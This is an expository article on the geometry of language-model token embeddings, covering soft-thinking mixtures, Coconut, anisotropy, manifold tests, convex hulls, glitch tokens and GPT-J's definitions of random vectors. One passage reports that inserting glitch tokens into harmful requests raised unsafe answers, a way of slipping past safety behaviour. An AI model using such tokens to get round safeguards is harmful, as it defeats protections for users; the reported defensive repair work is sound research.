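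Random pairs would be a fairer test than ten hand-picked words. In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) ran a test close to this. They averaged randomly chosen tokens with equal weights and fed the result to Pythia-1B, a small language model. They measured how uncertain the model's predictions were at each layer using the logit lens, which applies the model's final step to an earlier activation to show which tokens it would predict there.

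In the trained model, uncertainty fell steeply in the last layers, however many tokens were in the mixture. In a copy with random weights, it stayed close to the maximum. The drop appeared gradually across versions of the model saved during training. So training on ordinary text leads the model to make a confident prediction even when the input is a mixture of random words. But the measurement doesn't show which word the model predicted, or whether the prediction was related to the words in the mixture.

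### Mixtures as a way of reasoning

Some systems use mixtures on purpose. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. At each step the model calculates probabilities for the next token, one token is chosen, and the alternatives are lost. Soft Thinking, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps them by feeding back a weighted average of token embeddings:

next input = p₁ × e₁ + p₂ × e₂ + …

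Here e₁ is the embedding of the most probable token and p₁ is its probability, and so on. In practice the sum includes only the most probable tokens, with their probabilities rescaled to add up to 1. The model returns to ordinary text for the final answer. The method needs no extra training and is meant to let the model explore several lines of reasoning at once.

Zhang and colleagues reported slightly better results on mathematics. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, did not. They tested three models with 32 billion parameters on eight sets of problems in mathematics, science and programming. The table gives the average scores:

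| Method | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | QwQ | Skywork-OR1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the most probable token | 71.6 | 82.6 | 76.9 |
| Draw a token at random by probability | 78.5 | 82.4 | 83.0 |
| Soft Thinking | 72.1 | 80.1 | 79.2 |
| Soft Thinking with added randomness | 79.6 | 83.0 | 83.4 |

Plain Soft Thinking did worse than drawing tokens at random in all three models. The version in the last row adds random noise to the probabilities before mixing, so that a less likely token sometimes gets the largest weight. It scored highest, but beat random drawing by only 0.4 to 1.1 points. Most of the improvement over plain Soft Thinking therefore comes from the randomness, and the mixing adds little.

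### Does the model follow both words?

Wu and colleagues compared QwQ's predictions after a mixture with its predictions after each of the mixture's two strongest tokens alone. Over nearly a million steps, the predictions after the mixture were usually almost the same as those after the strongest token and very different from those after the second-strongest.

This could be because most of the weight in each mixture tended to fall on a single token. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues measured the weights in QwQ and found that, on average, they were about as one-sided as a 96%–4% split between two tokens. Many of the tokens were also punctuation marks or formatting characters, so a mixture of two kinds of bracket was more typical than a mixture of two ideas.

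Both groups therefore tried more balanced mixtures. Wu and colleagues picked steps where the two strongest tokens led to different predictions, and set their weights to 0.6 and 0.4. They used the logit lens to compare the mixture with each token on its own. In the first two or three layers, the mixture's predictions overlapped increasingly with those of both tokens. After that, the overlap with the stronger token kept rising until it was complete, while the overlap with the weaker one shrank, staying above zero only because the two tokens had some predictions in common.

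Rizvi-Martel and colleagues gave equal weights to the 3, 10 or 15 most probable tokens. By the middle layers, the activations were still close to those for the most probable token alone. Since the weights no longer favoured that token, the model may have used the preceding text to identify it. Or many of the tokens may have been near-equivalents that would have produced similar activations anyway. Accuracy on 500 mathematics problems was 94.0% with equal weights for three tokens, compared with 97.1% for ordinary text.

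These results come from tokens that all made some sense at the same point in a text. *Cat* and *integral* would rarely fit the same position, but if the same process applies to them, the effect of mixing them should depend heavily on the surrounding sentence. The mixture might well act as *cat* after "the vet examined the" and as *integral* after "evaluate the definite", but none of these studies tested this.

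According to *CoTS* (2026), repeatedly feeding mixtures back into a model that was not trained on them can make it drift or repeat itself. To counter this, *CoTS* averages each mixture with the embedding of one token sampled in the usual way. *SofT-GRPO* (2025), which uses reinforcement learning to train models on mixtures, cautions that a model can't interpret every average of token embeddings equally well.

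### Models trained to use mixtures

A model might learn to keep several options open if its training rewarded this. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* with Coconut ("chain of continuous thought"), which uses the last layer's activation directly as the next input. This "continuous thought" can be any vector the last layer produces, rather than an average of token embeddings.

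Training started with GPT-2 and examples of written reasoning. In the first stage, the model learned from the full text. Each later stage replaced one more step of the reasoning with continuous thoughts, and the model had to predict only the remaining text. By the end, it answered questions without writing out any reasoning.

One task, ProsQA, gives the model invented facts such as "every dax is a wug", and the model has to find a chain of them that leads to the right answer. To examine a continuous thought, Hao and colleagues made the model switch back to words after it. In one example, four next steps were possible. After one thought, the most probable was *lempus*, at 0.33. After two, it was *rorpus*, on a different branch, at 0.87. They interpret this as a search that follows several branches at once and drops the bad ones later.

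Coconut answered 97.0% of these questions correctly, compared with 77.5% for written reasoning. But the same staged training without continuous thoughts reached 95.5%, so the thoughts can explain little of the improvement. They mattered more for school mathematics, where accuracy was 34.1% with them and 21.6% without, though written reasoning was still better, at 42.9%.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained GPT-2 and three other existing models on ProsQA in the same way, then removed the continuous thoughts during testing. Accuracy fell by at most one percentage point. The final answer was already the most probable one at the first thought, which suggests that the models had found a shortcut from question to answer instead of searching step by step.

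Small models trained from scratch on a simplified version of the task behaved differently. With two layers, they reached 94.5% accuracy with continuous thoughts and 13.8% without them. Midway through a problem, the probability in their continuous thoughts was highest for the correct next step, but a substantial share remained on the alternatives. A useful mixture should look like this, although the vocabulary had only 40 tokens and the task was designed to reward such mixtures.

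Width mattered more than depth when the models used thoughts. At about 15 million parameters each, a model with two wide layers scored 96% with thoughts and 31% without, while one with twelve narrow layers scored 72% with thoughts and 70% without. This fits the earlier estimate that the number of items a sum can hold grows with its dimensions, though the experiment did not test that formula.

Training on ordinary text alone does not require a language model to keep two words distinct within one input vector. It rewards confident prediction of a single next token, which Rizvi-Martel and colleagues consider the main cause of the collapse. Fine-tuning did not eliminate the collapse in the models they tested.

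### A decoder for points between films

Another approach is to train a model to describe vectors in words. Tennenholtz, Chow and colleagues (2023) did this for films in *Demystifying Embedding Spaces using Large Language Models*. A separate program calculated a vector for each film from plot descriptions and reviews. A small network, the adapter, then converted this vector into one that could replace a token embedding in Google's PaLM 2 language model.

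The researchers used a larger version of PaLM 2 to generate summaries, reviews and comparisons from the films' titles, then trained the decoder to produce the same texts from the vectors alone. They trained the adapter first and then the whole model, on 24 kinds of task.

To check the results, the researchers had 100 people rate, from 0 to 1, how well the texts matched the plots of films left out of the training. Summaries scored 0.87, but descriptions of what two films had in common scored only 0.37. The researchers also turned each text back into a vector, using the program that had produced the film vectors, and compared it with the original vector. The average cosine for summaries was 0.91. Finally, they tested whether the texts could predict how viewers' ratings would rank the films.

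A point halfway between two films has no real plot to compare a description with, so the researchers turned each description back into a vector and checked how close it was to the intended point. When they mixed various films with *Forrest Gump*, the decoder's descriptions were closer than those of GPT-4 and the larger PaLM 2, which had been given text examples and instructions to combine the films. The match tended to be worse for points farther from both films.

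This is a better check than judging whether a fluent description is plausible, because a description of the wrong film should score lower. But if the program that made the vectors ignores some aspect of a film, the decoder can invent details about it without lowering the score. A cosine of 0.91 is also hard to judge without knowing the typical cosine between two unrelated films, as the high values for BERT's compound words showed.

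The decoder learned what such vectors stand for from thousands of examples, all of them about films, so its success also doesn't show that an ordinary language model could interpret them. A similar decoder for words could no doubt produce a definition for *cat* + *integral*, but the definition would depend on how the decoder had been trained to interpret vectors that lie between words.

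## How much of embedding space do the words occupy?

A mixture of two words is a non-token vector, a point in embedding space that is not the embedding of any token. Almost every point in the space is a non-token vector. Calling all these points "unused" can mean three different things.

### Three meanings of "unused"

In the simplest sense, a point in embedding space is empty if no token is there. GPT-J has 50,257 tokens, so they occupy 50,257 points and every other point is empty.

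Another meaning is that no text can produce the vector. At a model's input, this is nearly the same as the previous meaning, because text can supply only the vectors in the embedding matrix. In later layers, text can produce far more activations than there are tokens, though not every possible one.

"Unused" can also mean that the model never processed a vector near that point during training. Token embeddings start at random positions and move in many small steps, so the model also trains on vectors that no longer belong to any token once training ends. Conversely, the model has had almost no training on the embeddings of glitch tokens, which are so rare in the training text that their embeddings hardly moved from their random starting positions. A model trained on mixtures may have processed vectors close to the midpoint between *apples* and *bananas*, even though no token sits there.

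### Calculating the emptiness

Tokens are single points with no volume, so they fill none of the space. A more useful measure is how much of the space is near a token. Layer normalisation removes much of the effect of a vector's length, so the calculation below uses directions. It counts a direction as near a token if the angle between them is less than 60° (a cosine above 0.5).

| Dimensions | Share of directions within 60° of a given vector |
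|---|---|
| 2 | 33% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 10 | 6% |
| 300 | about 10⁻²⁰ |
| 4,096 | less than 10⁻²⁵⁵ |

The last row follows from a general limit. For an angle θ below 90° in d dimensions,

share ≤ ½ × (sin θ)^(d − 1)

GPT-J's embeddings have 4,096 dimensions, so the fraction of directions within 60° of any one token is less than (sin 60°)⁴⁰⁹⁵, or about 10⁻²⁵⁶. Even if none of the regions around its tokens overlapped, the whole vocabulary would cover less than 10⁻²⁵⁰ of all directions. The three million Google News vectors have only 300 dimensions, but their regions still cover no more than about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ of all directions.

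Even if "near" means within 80° (a cosine of 0.17), GPT-J's vocabulary covers less than 10⁻²² of all directions. Counting the positions that tokens passed through in training adds little. Even with a million different positions per token, the vocabulary would cover less than 10⁻²⁴⁴ of all directions at a limit of 60°.

This emptiness is unavoidable, because a model with 4,096 dimensions would need more than 10²⁵⁵ tokens to cover every direction. A nearly empty space therefore isn't evidence that training went wrong or that the model has unused capacity.

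The same geometry makes random directions nearly perpendicular. Half of all directions lie within 90° of a given vector, but almost none lie within 80°, so by symmetry nearly all lie between 80° and 100°. If two vectors each have 4,096 entries that are +1 or −1 at random, their dot product is the sum of 4,096 numbers that are also +1 or −1 at random. These mostly cancel, typically leaving a total about 64 above or below zero. Dividing by 4,096, the product of the vectors' lengths, gives a typical cosine of about 0.016 in size. About 95% of random pairs have an angle between 88.2° and 91.8°.

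### Where GPT-J's tokens lie

GPT-J's tokens are clustered away from the origin, the point where all coordinates are zero. Watkins measured their positions in *Mapping the semantic void*, an earlier post in the same series as the *transistor* and *broccoli* experiment. Every token is between 1.74 and 2.24 from the origin, and their centroid is 1.718 from it. Most tokens are between 0.9 and 1.1 from the centroid. About 500 are farther out, at up to 1.3, and about 1,000 are closer in, at as little as 0.06. Many of the most extreme cases are glitch tokens.

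Watkins first described this as the intersection of two hollow spheres, one of radius 2 around the origin and one of radius 1 around the centroid, which in three dimensions would be a ring. Commenters objected that a single round cloud centred away from the origin gives the same measurements. One of them generated random points around such a centre in 1,000 dimensions and found that they lay in both a thin shell around the origin and a smaller one around the centre. Watkins then added a note to the post accepting that the origin is not special, because the distances from any reference point would fall in a narrow band.

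Pythagoras' theorem connects the two radii. A token's embedding is the centroid plus the token's own deviation from it. If the two are perpendicular,

length² = 1.718² + 1² = 3.95

which gives a length of 1.99. When averaged over all tokens, this relation between squared lengths holds for any set of points, whatever its shape, because the deviations from a centroid cancel out. Once we know the distances from the centroid, the average length of the tokens therefore tells us nothing new about the cloud's shape.

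The bands are narrow because a squared distance is a sum of thousands of terms, and their random differences largely cancel. If the coordinates were independent and equally variable, distances from the centroid would typically differ from 1 by about 0.011. The actual band is several times wider, so GPT-J's tokens form a less regular cloud than the commenter's random points.

The picture of a ring is also misleading, because in 4,096 dimensions two spheres intersect in a sphere with one dimension fewer, which has no hole to go through.

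If deviations from the centroid are nearly perpendicular to each other, two tokens should usually be about √2, or 1.41, apart. This also explains why the midpoints between Watkins's ten words were about 0.7 from the centroid, since the midpoint between the tips of two perpendicular vectors of length 1 is 0.71 from their starting point.

However, the tokens point in similar directions when measured from the origin. The angle between a token and the centroid is typically about 30°, and the cosine between two tokens averages about 0.74. A cosine of 0.7 between two GPT-J tokens is therefore no evidence that they are related. Comparing meanings requires subtracting the centroid first.

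### The direction that words share

A centroid this far from the origin can't be due to chance. If 50,257 vectors of length 2 pointed in random directions, their average would be about 0.009 long. The actual centroid is nearly 200 times as long.

Word vectors have a shared direction too. Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, compared the length of the average vector with the average length of the vectors. The table gives some of their results, with GPT-J's token embeddings added for comparison:

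| Vectors | Average length | Length of the average vector | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec (Google News) | 2.04 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| GloVe | 8.30 | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| skip-gram (Wikipedia) | 2.32 | 1.25 | 0.54 |
| GPT-J token embeddings | about 2 | 1.718 | 0.86 |

The average cosine between two vectors is roughly the square of the ratio, or about 0.1 for the Google News vectors and 0.3 for the skip-gram vectors.

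Mu and Viswanath found that even after they subtracted the average vector, much of what remained lay in about ten of the 300 dimensions. The two strongest largely reflected how frequent a word is. Removing the average and the two or three strongest directions raised agreement with human similarity ratings by an average of 1.7 points out of 100. Analogies improved by only 0.4 points, which is to be expected because an offset such as woman − man already cancels whatever the two words share.

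### Why the words share a direction

Mimno and Thompson attributed the narrow cone of skip-gram vectors to negative sampling. At the start of training, all dot products are close to zero, so each false neighbour pushes a word away as strongly as the real neighbour pulls it closer. Five false neighbours together push five times as strongly as the real one pulls. The word vectors gather on one side of the space and the neighbour vectors on the opposite side. When they increased the number of false neighbours from 1 to 15, the word vectors pointed more strongly in the shared direction.

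GloVe does not use negative sampling, and its word and neighbour vectors do not separate in this way. Its shared direction depends on frequency, with common words on one side and rare words on the other.

The shared direction needs another explanation in language models. A model scores each possible next token by comparing its last activation h with that token's output vector, which is also the token's embedding in models with weight tying. Each training step moves the correct token's vector towards h and all the other tokens' vectors away from it. Some researchers thought this "common enemy effect" caused the shared direction.

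Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, showed that this explanation is incomplete. A wrong token moves away in proportion to the probability p that the model gave it, while the correct token moves closer in proportion to 1 − p. Suppose that the correct token had a probability of 0.4, a common wrong token 0.5 and a rare wrong token 0.1. The three movements are then

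+0.6h, −0.5h and −0.1h

They always add up to zero because probabilities add up to 1. The centroid therefore stays where it started under stochastic gradient descent, the simplest training method.

Most language models are trained with a different method, Adam, which takes larger steps for numbers that have had small gradients so far. This gives the embeddings of rare tokens larger steps. If the rare token's step in the example grows tenfold while the others stay the same, the movements add up to −0.9h, and the centroid shifts.

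To test this, Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk changed Adam so that all tokens get the same scaling. The table compares the two versions. The ratio is again the length of the centroid divided by the average length of the embeddings, and the last two columns give the correlation between cosines and human similarity ratings:

| Model and training text | Ratio, standard Adam | Ratio, modified Adam | Correlation, standard | Correlation, modified |
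|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million parameters, 20 billion tokens | 0.82 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.57 |
| 2.6 billion parameters, 210 billion tokens | 0.41 | 0.14 | 0.54 | 0.67 |

The larger model predicted text about equally well with either version, so the large shift was unnecessary. This is strong evidence that Adam causes most of the shift in models like these, which used weight tying. Some shift remained in the larger model, and Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suspect weight tying causes it. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) also attributes the effect to the output embeddings rather than the input embeddings.

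*Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) argues that a shared direction may not be simply a defect, because the grammatical structure of language may itself favour one.

In recent models the shared direction is often weak. Shravan (2026), in *Kronecker Embeddings*, measured the token embeddings of six:

| Model | Average cosine between tokens | Length of the centroid |
|---|---|---|
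| SmolLM2 135M | 0.45 | 2.18 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.05 | 21.99 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

Measured by cosine, GPT-OSS's shared direction is weaker than Llama's. Shravan calls GPT-OSS by far the most extreme case because its centroid is so long, but a centroid's length depends on the scale of the embeddings. With an average cosine of only 0.05, GPT-OSS's token vectors must be very long too. Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3, the two models with the lowest cosines, do not use weight tying. This fits the explanation above, though they also differ from the other models in size and training.

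### Do the tokens lie on a smooth surface?

A cloud of tokens could still have a simple shape. The world's towns are points in three-dimensional space, but they all lie on a two-dimensional surface. Many machine learning methods assume that data lie on or near a manifold, a smooth surface with the same number of dimensions throughout.

Robinson, Dey and Sweet (2024), in *The structure of the token space for large language models*, estimated the dimension around each token by counting its neighbours. If tokens are spread evenly over a flat sheet, doubling the radius around one of them takes in four times as many others. In a solid block it takes in eight times as many. In general,

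number of tokens within radius r ∝ r^(dimension)

so the dimension is the slope of a graph of log(number) against log(r).

GPT-2's embedding space has 768 dimensions. The median dimension was 498 for its tokens without digits and 16 for its tokens with digits. Llemma 7B, a model for mathematics, and Mistral 7B both have embedding spaces with 4,096 dimensions, but the median dimension for their tokens without digits was 10.5 and 5.6, respectively. Robinson and colleagues concluded that the tokens form pieces of different dimensions joined together, and that most of the embedding space is not close to any token.

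*Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) later turned this into a statistical test of each token for sudden changes in the slope of the graph. On a manifold that does not curve too sharply, the slope around a token should stay the same as the radius grows, so a significant change counts against a manifold.

They also tested a less strict assumption, that the tokens form a surface with some thickness, known as a fibre bundle. In a long strip of paper, for example, the count grows with the square of the radius within the strip's width, but only in proportion to the radius beyond it. The slope may therefore fall as the radius grows, but a significant rise is evidence against even a thickened surface.

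The table shows the median dimensions and the number of tokens at which each assumption failed:

| Model | Number of tokens | Dimension at small radius | Dimension at larger radius | Not a manifold | Not a fibre bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 389 | 14 | 68 | 19 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 4,096 | 11 | 33 | 1 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 48 | 6 | 40 | 3 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 108 | 5 | 54 | 0 |

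Only about one token in a thousand fails the test. The significance threshold was also one in a thousand, so without a correction for multiple testing, chance alone would produce about 50 failures in GPT-2 and 32 in Mistral, close to the actual numbers. Robinson and colleagues say their p-values include this correction, so the count of irregular tokens depends heavily on it. The strongest individual results are harder to attribute to chance. In GPT-2, the lowest p-value was about 3 in 100 million, for the word fragment *Xan*.

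Their other argument is that the estimated dimension varies widely from token to token, whereas a single manifold has the same dimension everywhere. In GPT-2, at small radius, a quarter of the tokens have an estimated dimension of 20 or less and another quarter have 531 or more.

High estimates need caution, however, because they depend on tiny differences in distance. With 389 dimensions, increasing the radius by 2.8% would raise the count from one token to all 50,257. Nearly equal distances are normal in a high-dimensional cloud, as with GPT-J's narrow bands.

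*Probing the topology of the space of tokens with structured prompts* (Robinson, Dey and Kushner, 2025) provides some evidence that the lower dimensions matter more to the model. The researchers prompted Llemma with each of its tokens and recorded the three highest probabilities at each of the next 30 positions, which gave 90 numbers per token without access to the embedding matrix. Dimensions estimated from these numbers were close to those of the embeddings at larger radius, usually around 5 to 10. The researchers suggest that the low-dimensional part represents meaning, while the extra dimensions at small radius are mostly noise.

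Close neighbours in the embedding matrix are often trivial. Shravan found that the tokens nearest to *run* in DeepSeek-V3 were all *run* itself with a capital letter, a space or a full stop. *Running* and *runner* were not among the top five.

The effect of an irregular token on a model's output is uncertain. Robinson and colleagues predict that prompts containing such tokens give less stable answers, but their experiments covered only the embeddings, and they left testing this prediction to future work.

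### Is new data inside the region that training covered?

Even if the tokens do not fill the space, they may enclose a region where inputs are similar to those the model was trained on. The usual candidate for this region is the convex hull of the training points, the set of all their weighted averages with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. The hull of three points is a triangle, and the hull of a vocabulary contains every such mixture of its token embeddings.

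Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argued that new data almost never fall inside the hull of the training data once there are more than about 100 dimensions. They cite a theorem for points drawn evenly from a ball. As the number of dimensions d grows, a new point is likely to be inside the hull only if the number of earlier points exceeds about

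2^(d/2) / d

For 100 dimensions this is about 11 trillion points, and for 4,096 it is about 10⁶¹³.

Real data are less evenly spread, so Balestriero and colleagues also tested images. A trained image-recognition network computes 512 numbers for each picture, and they selected some of these at random. With 10 numbers per picture, 90% of new pictures from the ImageNet collection were inside the hull of a million training pictures. The share fell to 26% with 20 numbers and to 1% with 30. Such networks still recognise new pictures well, so being outside the hull does not mean that a network will fail.

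Even if the data lie on a curved surface of few dimensions, new points may still fall outside the hull. For example, *February* lies between *January* and *March* on the circle of months, but outside the hull of the other eleven months, because the straight line from *January* to *March* passes inside the circle.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) replied in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* that one should measure along the curved surface. He trained a second network to compress the 128 numbers in the last hidden layer of an image classifier to four or eight, which was enough to preserve the classifier's accuracy. Most new pictures were inside the hull in this compressed space, but their distance to the training examples predicted accuracy better than whether they were inside the hull. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) concludes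 that both sides are probably right, because a new case can be outside the hull and still lie between known cases on the surface.

For a language model, the hull is both too broad and too narrow as a definition of "visited". The midpoint between *transistor* and *broccoli* is inside the hull of the token embeddings, but ordinary training never gives the model that vector as an input. Activations from a new sentence may well be outside the hull of all the training activations, yet models handle new sentences all the time. "Unvisited" is therefore better treated as a matter of degree, measured by how far a vector is from those that occurred in training. At the input layer, new text only reuses the same token embeddings in a different order, so a vector far from all of them can appear there only if someone inserts it.

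## What does a model say about a point where no word sits?

Text normally gives a model only token embeddings that it has processed many times. Glitch tokens are the exception, because training hardly changed their embeddings. Two researchers found these tokens by accident in early 2023. One of the researchers, Matthew Watkins, later inserted random vectors into GPT-J and had the model define them.

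### The discovery of glitch tokens

In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) sorted the token embeddings of GPT-2 and GPT-J into clusters of related tokens. To find out what each cluster had in common, they looked up the token nearest to its centre. The same odd tokens kept appearing, including *SolidGoldMagikarp*, *TheNitromeFan* and *cloneembedreportprint*, usually for clusters they did not belong to.

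Many of these tokens are among the closest to the centroid of the whole vocabulary. In GPT-J, *SolidGoldMagikarp* is 0.063 from the centroid, while most tokens are about 1 away. This explains why it kept coming up. Suppose the tokens in a large cluster are all at distance 1 from the centroid, and the average cosine between them, measured from the centroid, is c. The cluster's centre is then about √c from the centroid and √(1 − c) from each of its own tokens. If c is below 0.5, a token at the centroid is closer to the cluster's centre than the cluster's own tokens are.

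Rumbelow and Watkins then asked OpenAI's models to repeat the strings. ChatGPT repeated *SolidGoldMagikarp* as *distribute* and *TheNitromeFan* as *182*. A version of GPT-3 gave answers such as "I can't hear you", insulted the user, or named a different glitch token. Of the 50,257 tokens, 374 caused problems. About 241 were milder cases, often word fragments that the model completed, such as *ignty*, which it turned into *sovereignty*. The researchers called the other 133 "truly weird".

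In a follow-up, *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), they gave three models a few examples of the task and then a new string to repeat. The table shows how often the models succeeded:

| Model | 85 glitch tokens | 100 English words | 100 nonsense strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 21% | 82% | 89% |
| GPT-2 XL | 51% | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-J | 20% | 100% | 100% |

The nonsense strings were also unfamiliar, but a model receives them as a series of familiar tokens. The low scores for glitch tokens therefore probably come from their vectors, not from the strings being unfamiliar.

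Glitch tokens can be far from the centroid. In GPT-2 XL, many of them are among the farthest tokens from it, at a distance of about 3.3 compared with an average of 1.8.

### Why training leaves some embeddings behind

Developers fix a model's vocabulary before training and may use different text for each step. A commenter on *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* found five of the strings, including *SolidGoldMagikarp*, in a list of the most active users of a Reddit forum whose members count upwards together, one number per post. These usernames presumably appeared often enough in the vocabulary text to become tokens. Other commenters suggested that OpenAI then left the posts out of the training text because they contained little but numbers. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) likewise says that glitch tokens occur too rarely in training to form stable embeddings.

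If a model has separate input and output vectors, a token's input embedding affects the predictions only when the token appears in the text. For all other texts its gradient is zero, so without weight decay an unused embedding keeps its random starting value. Many training methods apply weight decay, which multiplies each number in the embedding by slightly less than 1 at every step. With a factor of 0.99999, an unused embedding would shrink to 37% of its original length after 100,000 steps.

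With weight tying, a token's embedding is also its output vector, so each training step pushes an unused token's embedding slightly away from the current activation. All unused tokens get almost the same push, so their embeddings move together without gaining information about what the individual tokens mean.

GPT-J is harder to explain because, according to a commenter, it does not use weight tying, so its unused embeddings should have stayed near the origin. Instead they are about 1.7 from it, close to the centroid, and Rumbelow and Watkins had no good explanation for this. The 28 tokens closest to the centroid are all between 0.0618 and 0.0642 from it. This narrow range fits random vectors with 4,096 independent coordinates of equal spread, whose lengths would typically differ by about 1%. The 28 embeddings therefore look like their random starting values, all shifted by the same vector.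 The cause of such a shift is unclear.

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, automate the search for under-trained tokens. In models with separate input and output vectors, they look for unusually short embeddings. In models with weight tying, they look for vectors that point in nearly the same direction as those of known unused tokens. They then prompt the model to repeat each candidate. Typically, 0.1% to 1% of a vocabulary is under-trained, which is 128 to 1,280 tokens in a vocabulary of 128,000.

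### Glitch tokens in recent models

Newer models still have glitch tokens. In *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, Finke (2025) asked GPT-5 to repeat the Abkhaz word for *population*, and it answered with a word that apparently means *people* in Malayalam. The meaning was close even though the language was wrong, so the token's embedding must have had some training.

OpenAI does not publish GPT-5's embeddings, but GPT-5 uses the same list of tokens as the open model GPT-OSS. In GPT-OSS, about 936 embeddings have a length of about 2, while the longest exceed 200. Almost all of the short ones belong to reserved tokens and single bytes that text rarely or never contains. Finke also found Chinese spam phrases with very long embeddings, many of which GPT-5 and GPT-OSS could not translate reliably. A short embedding is a good sign that a token went unused, but a search for short embeddings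 would miss these phrases.

In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested every token in ten open models, including Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8. They call a token a glitch token if the model fails to repeat it, spell it or count its characters. The models failed at least one of these tasks for between 11.9% and 19.5% of tokens. This definition is much broader than Land and Bartolo's, so the figures do not show that glitch tokens have become more common. A model may miscount the letters of a word that it otherwise handles well, and for 15% to 29% of the glitch tokens, the model failed only the counting task.

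Their repair method replaces each glitch token with a series of ordinary tokens that spell the same string, using the series that works best in tests. The text and the model stay unchanged. This fixed 85% of the glitch tokens, which is good evidence that the problem lies in how the string enters the model. When Tang and colleagues inserted glitch tokens into harmful requests, the repair also reduced the rate of unsafe answers from 23.4% to 6.1%.

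### Definitions of random points

Glitch tokens sit at only a few of the points that training hardly touched. For *Mapping the semantic void*, Watkins picked random points in GPT-J's embedding space, 100 at each of 112 distances from the centroid. Each vector took the place of a token embedding in the prompt "A typical definition of '…' is", which GPT-J then completed. The definitions followed a pattern:

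| Distance from centroid | Typical definitions |
|---|---|
| 0 | "a person who is not a member of a group" |
| 0.5 | "a person who is a member of a group", with variations |
| 1 | mostly group membership, with some about authority, states of being or being able to do something |
| 1.2 to 2 | also religious orders, royalty, holes and animals |
| 2 to 200 | many small things, often round, flat or pointed, and made of metal, wood, stone or cloth |
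| over 500 | mostly group membership again |

The definitions varied most at distances of 5 to 10, far outside the region where the tokens lie. They included a needle-like tool for piercing, a nocturnal African mammal and "a small room or closet".

At distance 1 from the centroid, where most tokens lie, the definitions varied much less. In a later sample of 1,000 random points at distances between 0.9 and 1.1, 63% of the definitions were about membership, 13% about being able to do something, 11% about making something and 7% about states of being. Specific things such as broccoli hardly ever appeared. This is expected, because a random point at distance 1 from the centroid is about 1.41 from nearly every token.

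Watkins also tried two other prompts, 50 times at each of 18 distances. With "According to the dictionary, '…' means", about 90% of the definitions at a distance of 0.1 from the centroid were "'to be' or 'to become'". Mentioning the *Oxford English Dictionary* changed most of them to "'to be' or 'to have'". With both prompts, the definitions again became varied at distances of around 5 to 10 and general at very large distances, where group membership dominated. The prompt's wording therefore affects the general answer near the centroid, but the pattern stays the same.

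Watkins tentatively described the pattern as a crude ontology, a basic scheme the model uses to sort the world, and saw similarities to set theory in the definitions about groups. The counts behind the pattern are rough, because Watkins chose keywords for each theme after reading the definitions. "Group membership" covered every definition containing *member*, including those counted under "non-membership". All three prompts also asked for a dictionary-style definition, which encourages general phrases. One commenter suggested using the vector as a name or a verb in a story instead.

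### Sixteen models

In *What's up with all the non-Mormons?* (2024), Watkins ran the experiment on GPT-J and fifteen other open models from the GPT-2, Pythia, OpenLLaMA, Mistral and StableLM families, with 50 random points at each distance. Group membership was again the most common theme. Ten models defined at least one point as "a person who is not a member of the Church of England". Nine used the same phrase with "the clergy", and eight used it with the full official name of the Mormon church.

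The sixteen models' shared phrases could come from shared training text, which makes their agreement less impressive. GPT-J and the seven Pythia models learned from versions of the same collection of text, and the other models also learned largely from English web pages and books.

A given distance also means different things in different models. The average token is 0.17 from the centroid in Mistral 7B and 3.39 in GPT-2 small, so a point at distance 1 is much farther out than Mistral's average token but much closer in than GPT-2 small's. At very large distances, most models' outputs were about group membership again, but the two GPT-2 models and the three largest Pythia models produced nonsense and stray punctuation.

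These were all base models, trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. None is newer than early 2024, so the results may not carry over to current chat models.

Watkins could not insert vectors into GPT-3 because OpenAI never released its embeddings, but glitch tokens allowed an indirect test. GPT-3 defined *davidjl* as "a person who is not a Jew" and *inventoryQuantity* as "a small, usually round, ornament, especially one on a garment". Both definitions resemble the ones GPT-J gave for random points.

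### The definition of nothing

The most informative control uses no artificial vector. Watkins gave the models the same kind of prompt with nothing between the quotation marks:

A typical definition of '' would be '

Thirteen of the sixteen models answered with a definition about membership. GPT-2 XL's definition was about people outside the clergy, and two Pythia models again named the Mormon church. The base version of GPT-4, which a colleague of Watkins's could access, answered "a person who is not a member of the clergy". When the prompt began "According to my dictionary", it answered "to make a hole in something". With some randomness in word choice, its answers also included small round pieces of metal.

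The familiar themes therefore do not depend on an unusual vector. They are probably the model's default output when the prompt calls for a definition but gives no information about the word. The model still has to assign probabilities to the next token, and "a person who is" is a likely start because many dictionary entries begin that way. The default should also depend on the training text. When a commenter tried the same prompt on Cosmo-1B, which was trained mostly on text written by other models, it produced "the set of all functions from X to Y".

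*GlitchMiner* (2024) offers some indirect support. It found that models' predictions are more uncertain after glitch tokens than after normal ones. A model with little information about a word should show this kind of uncertainty.

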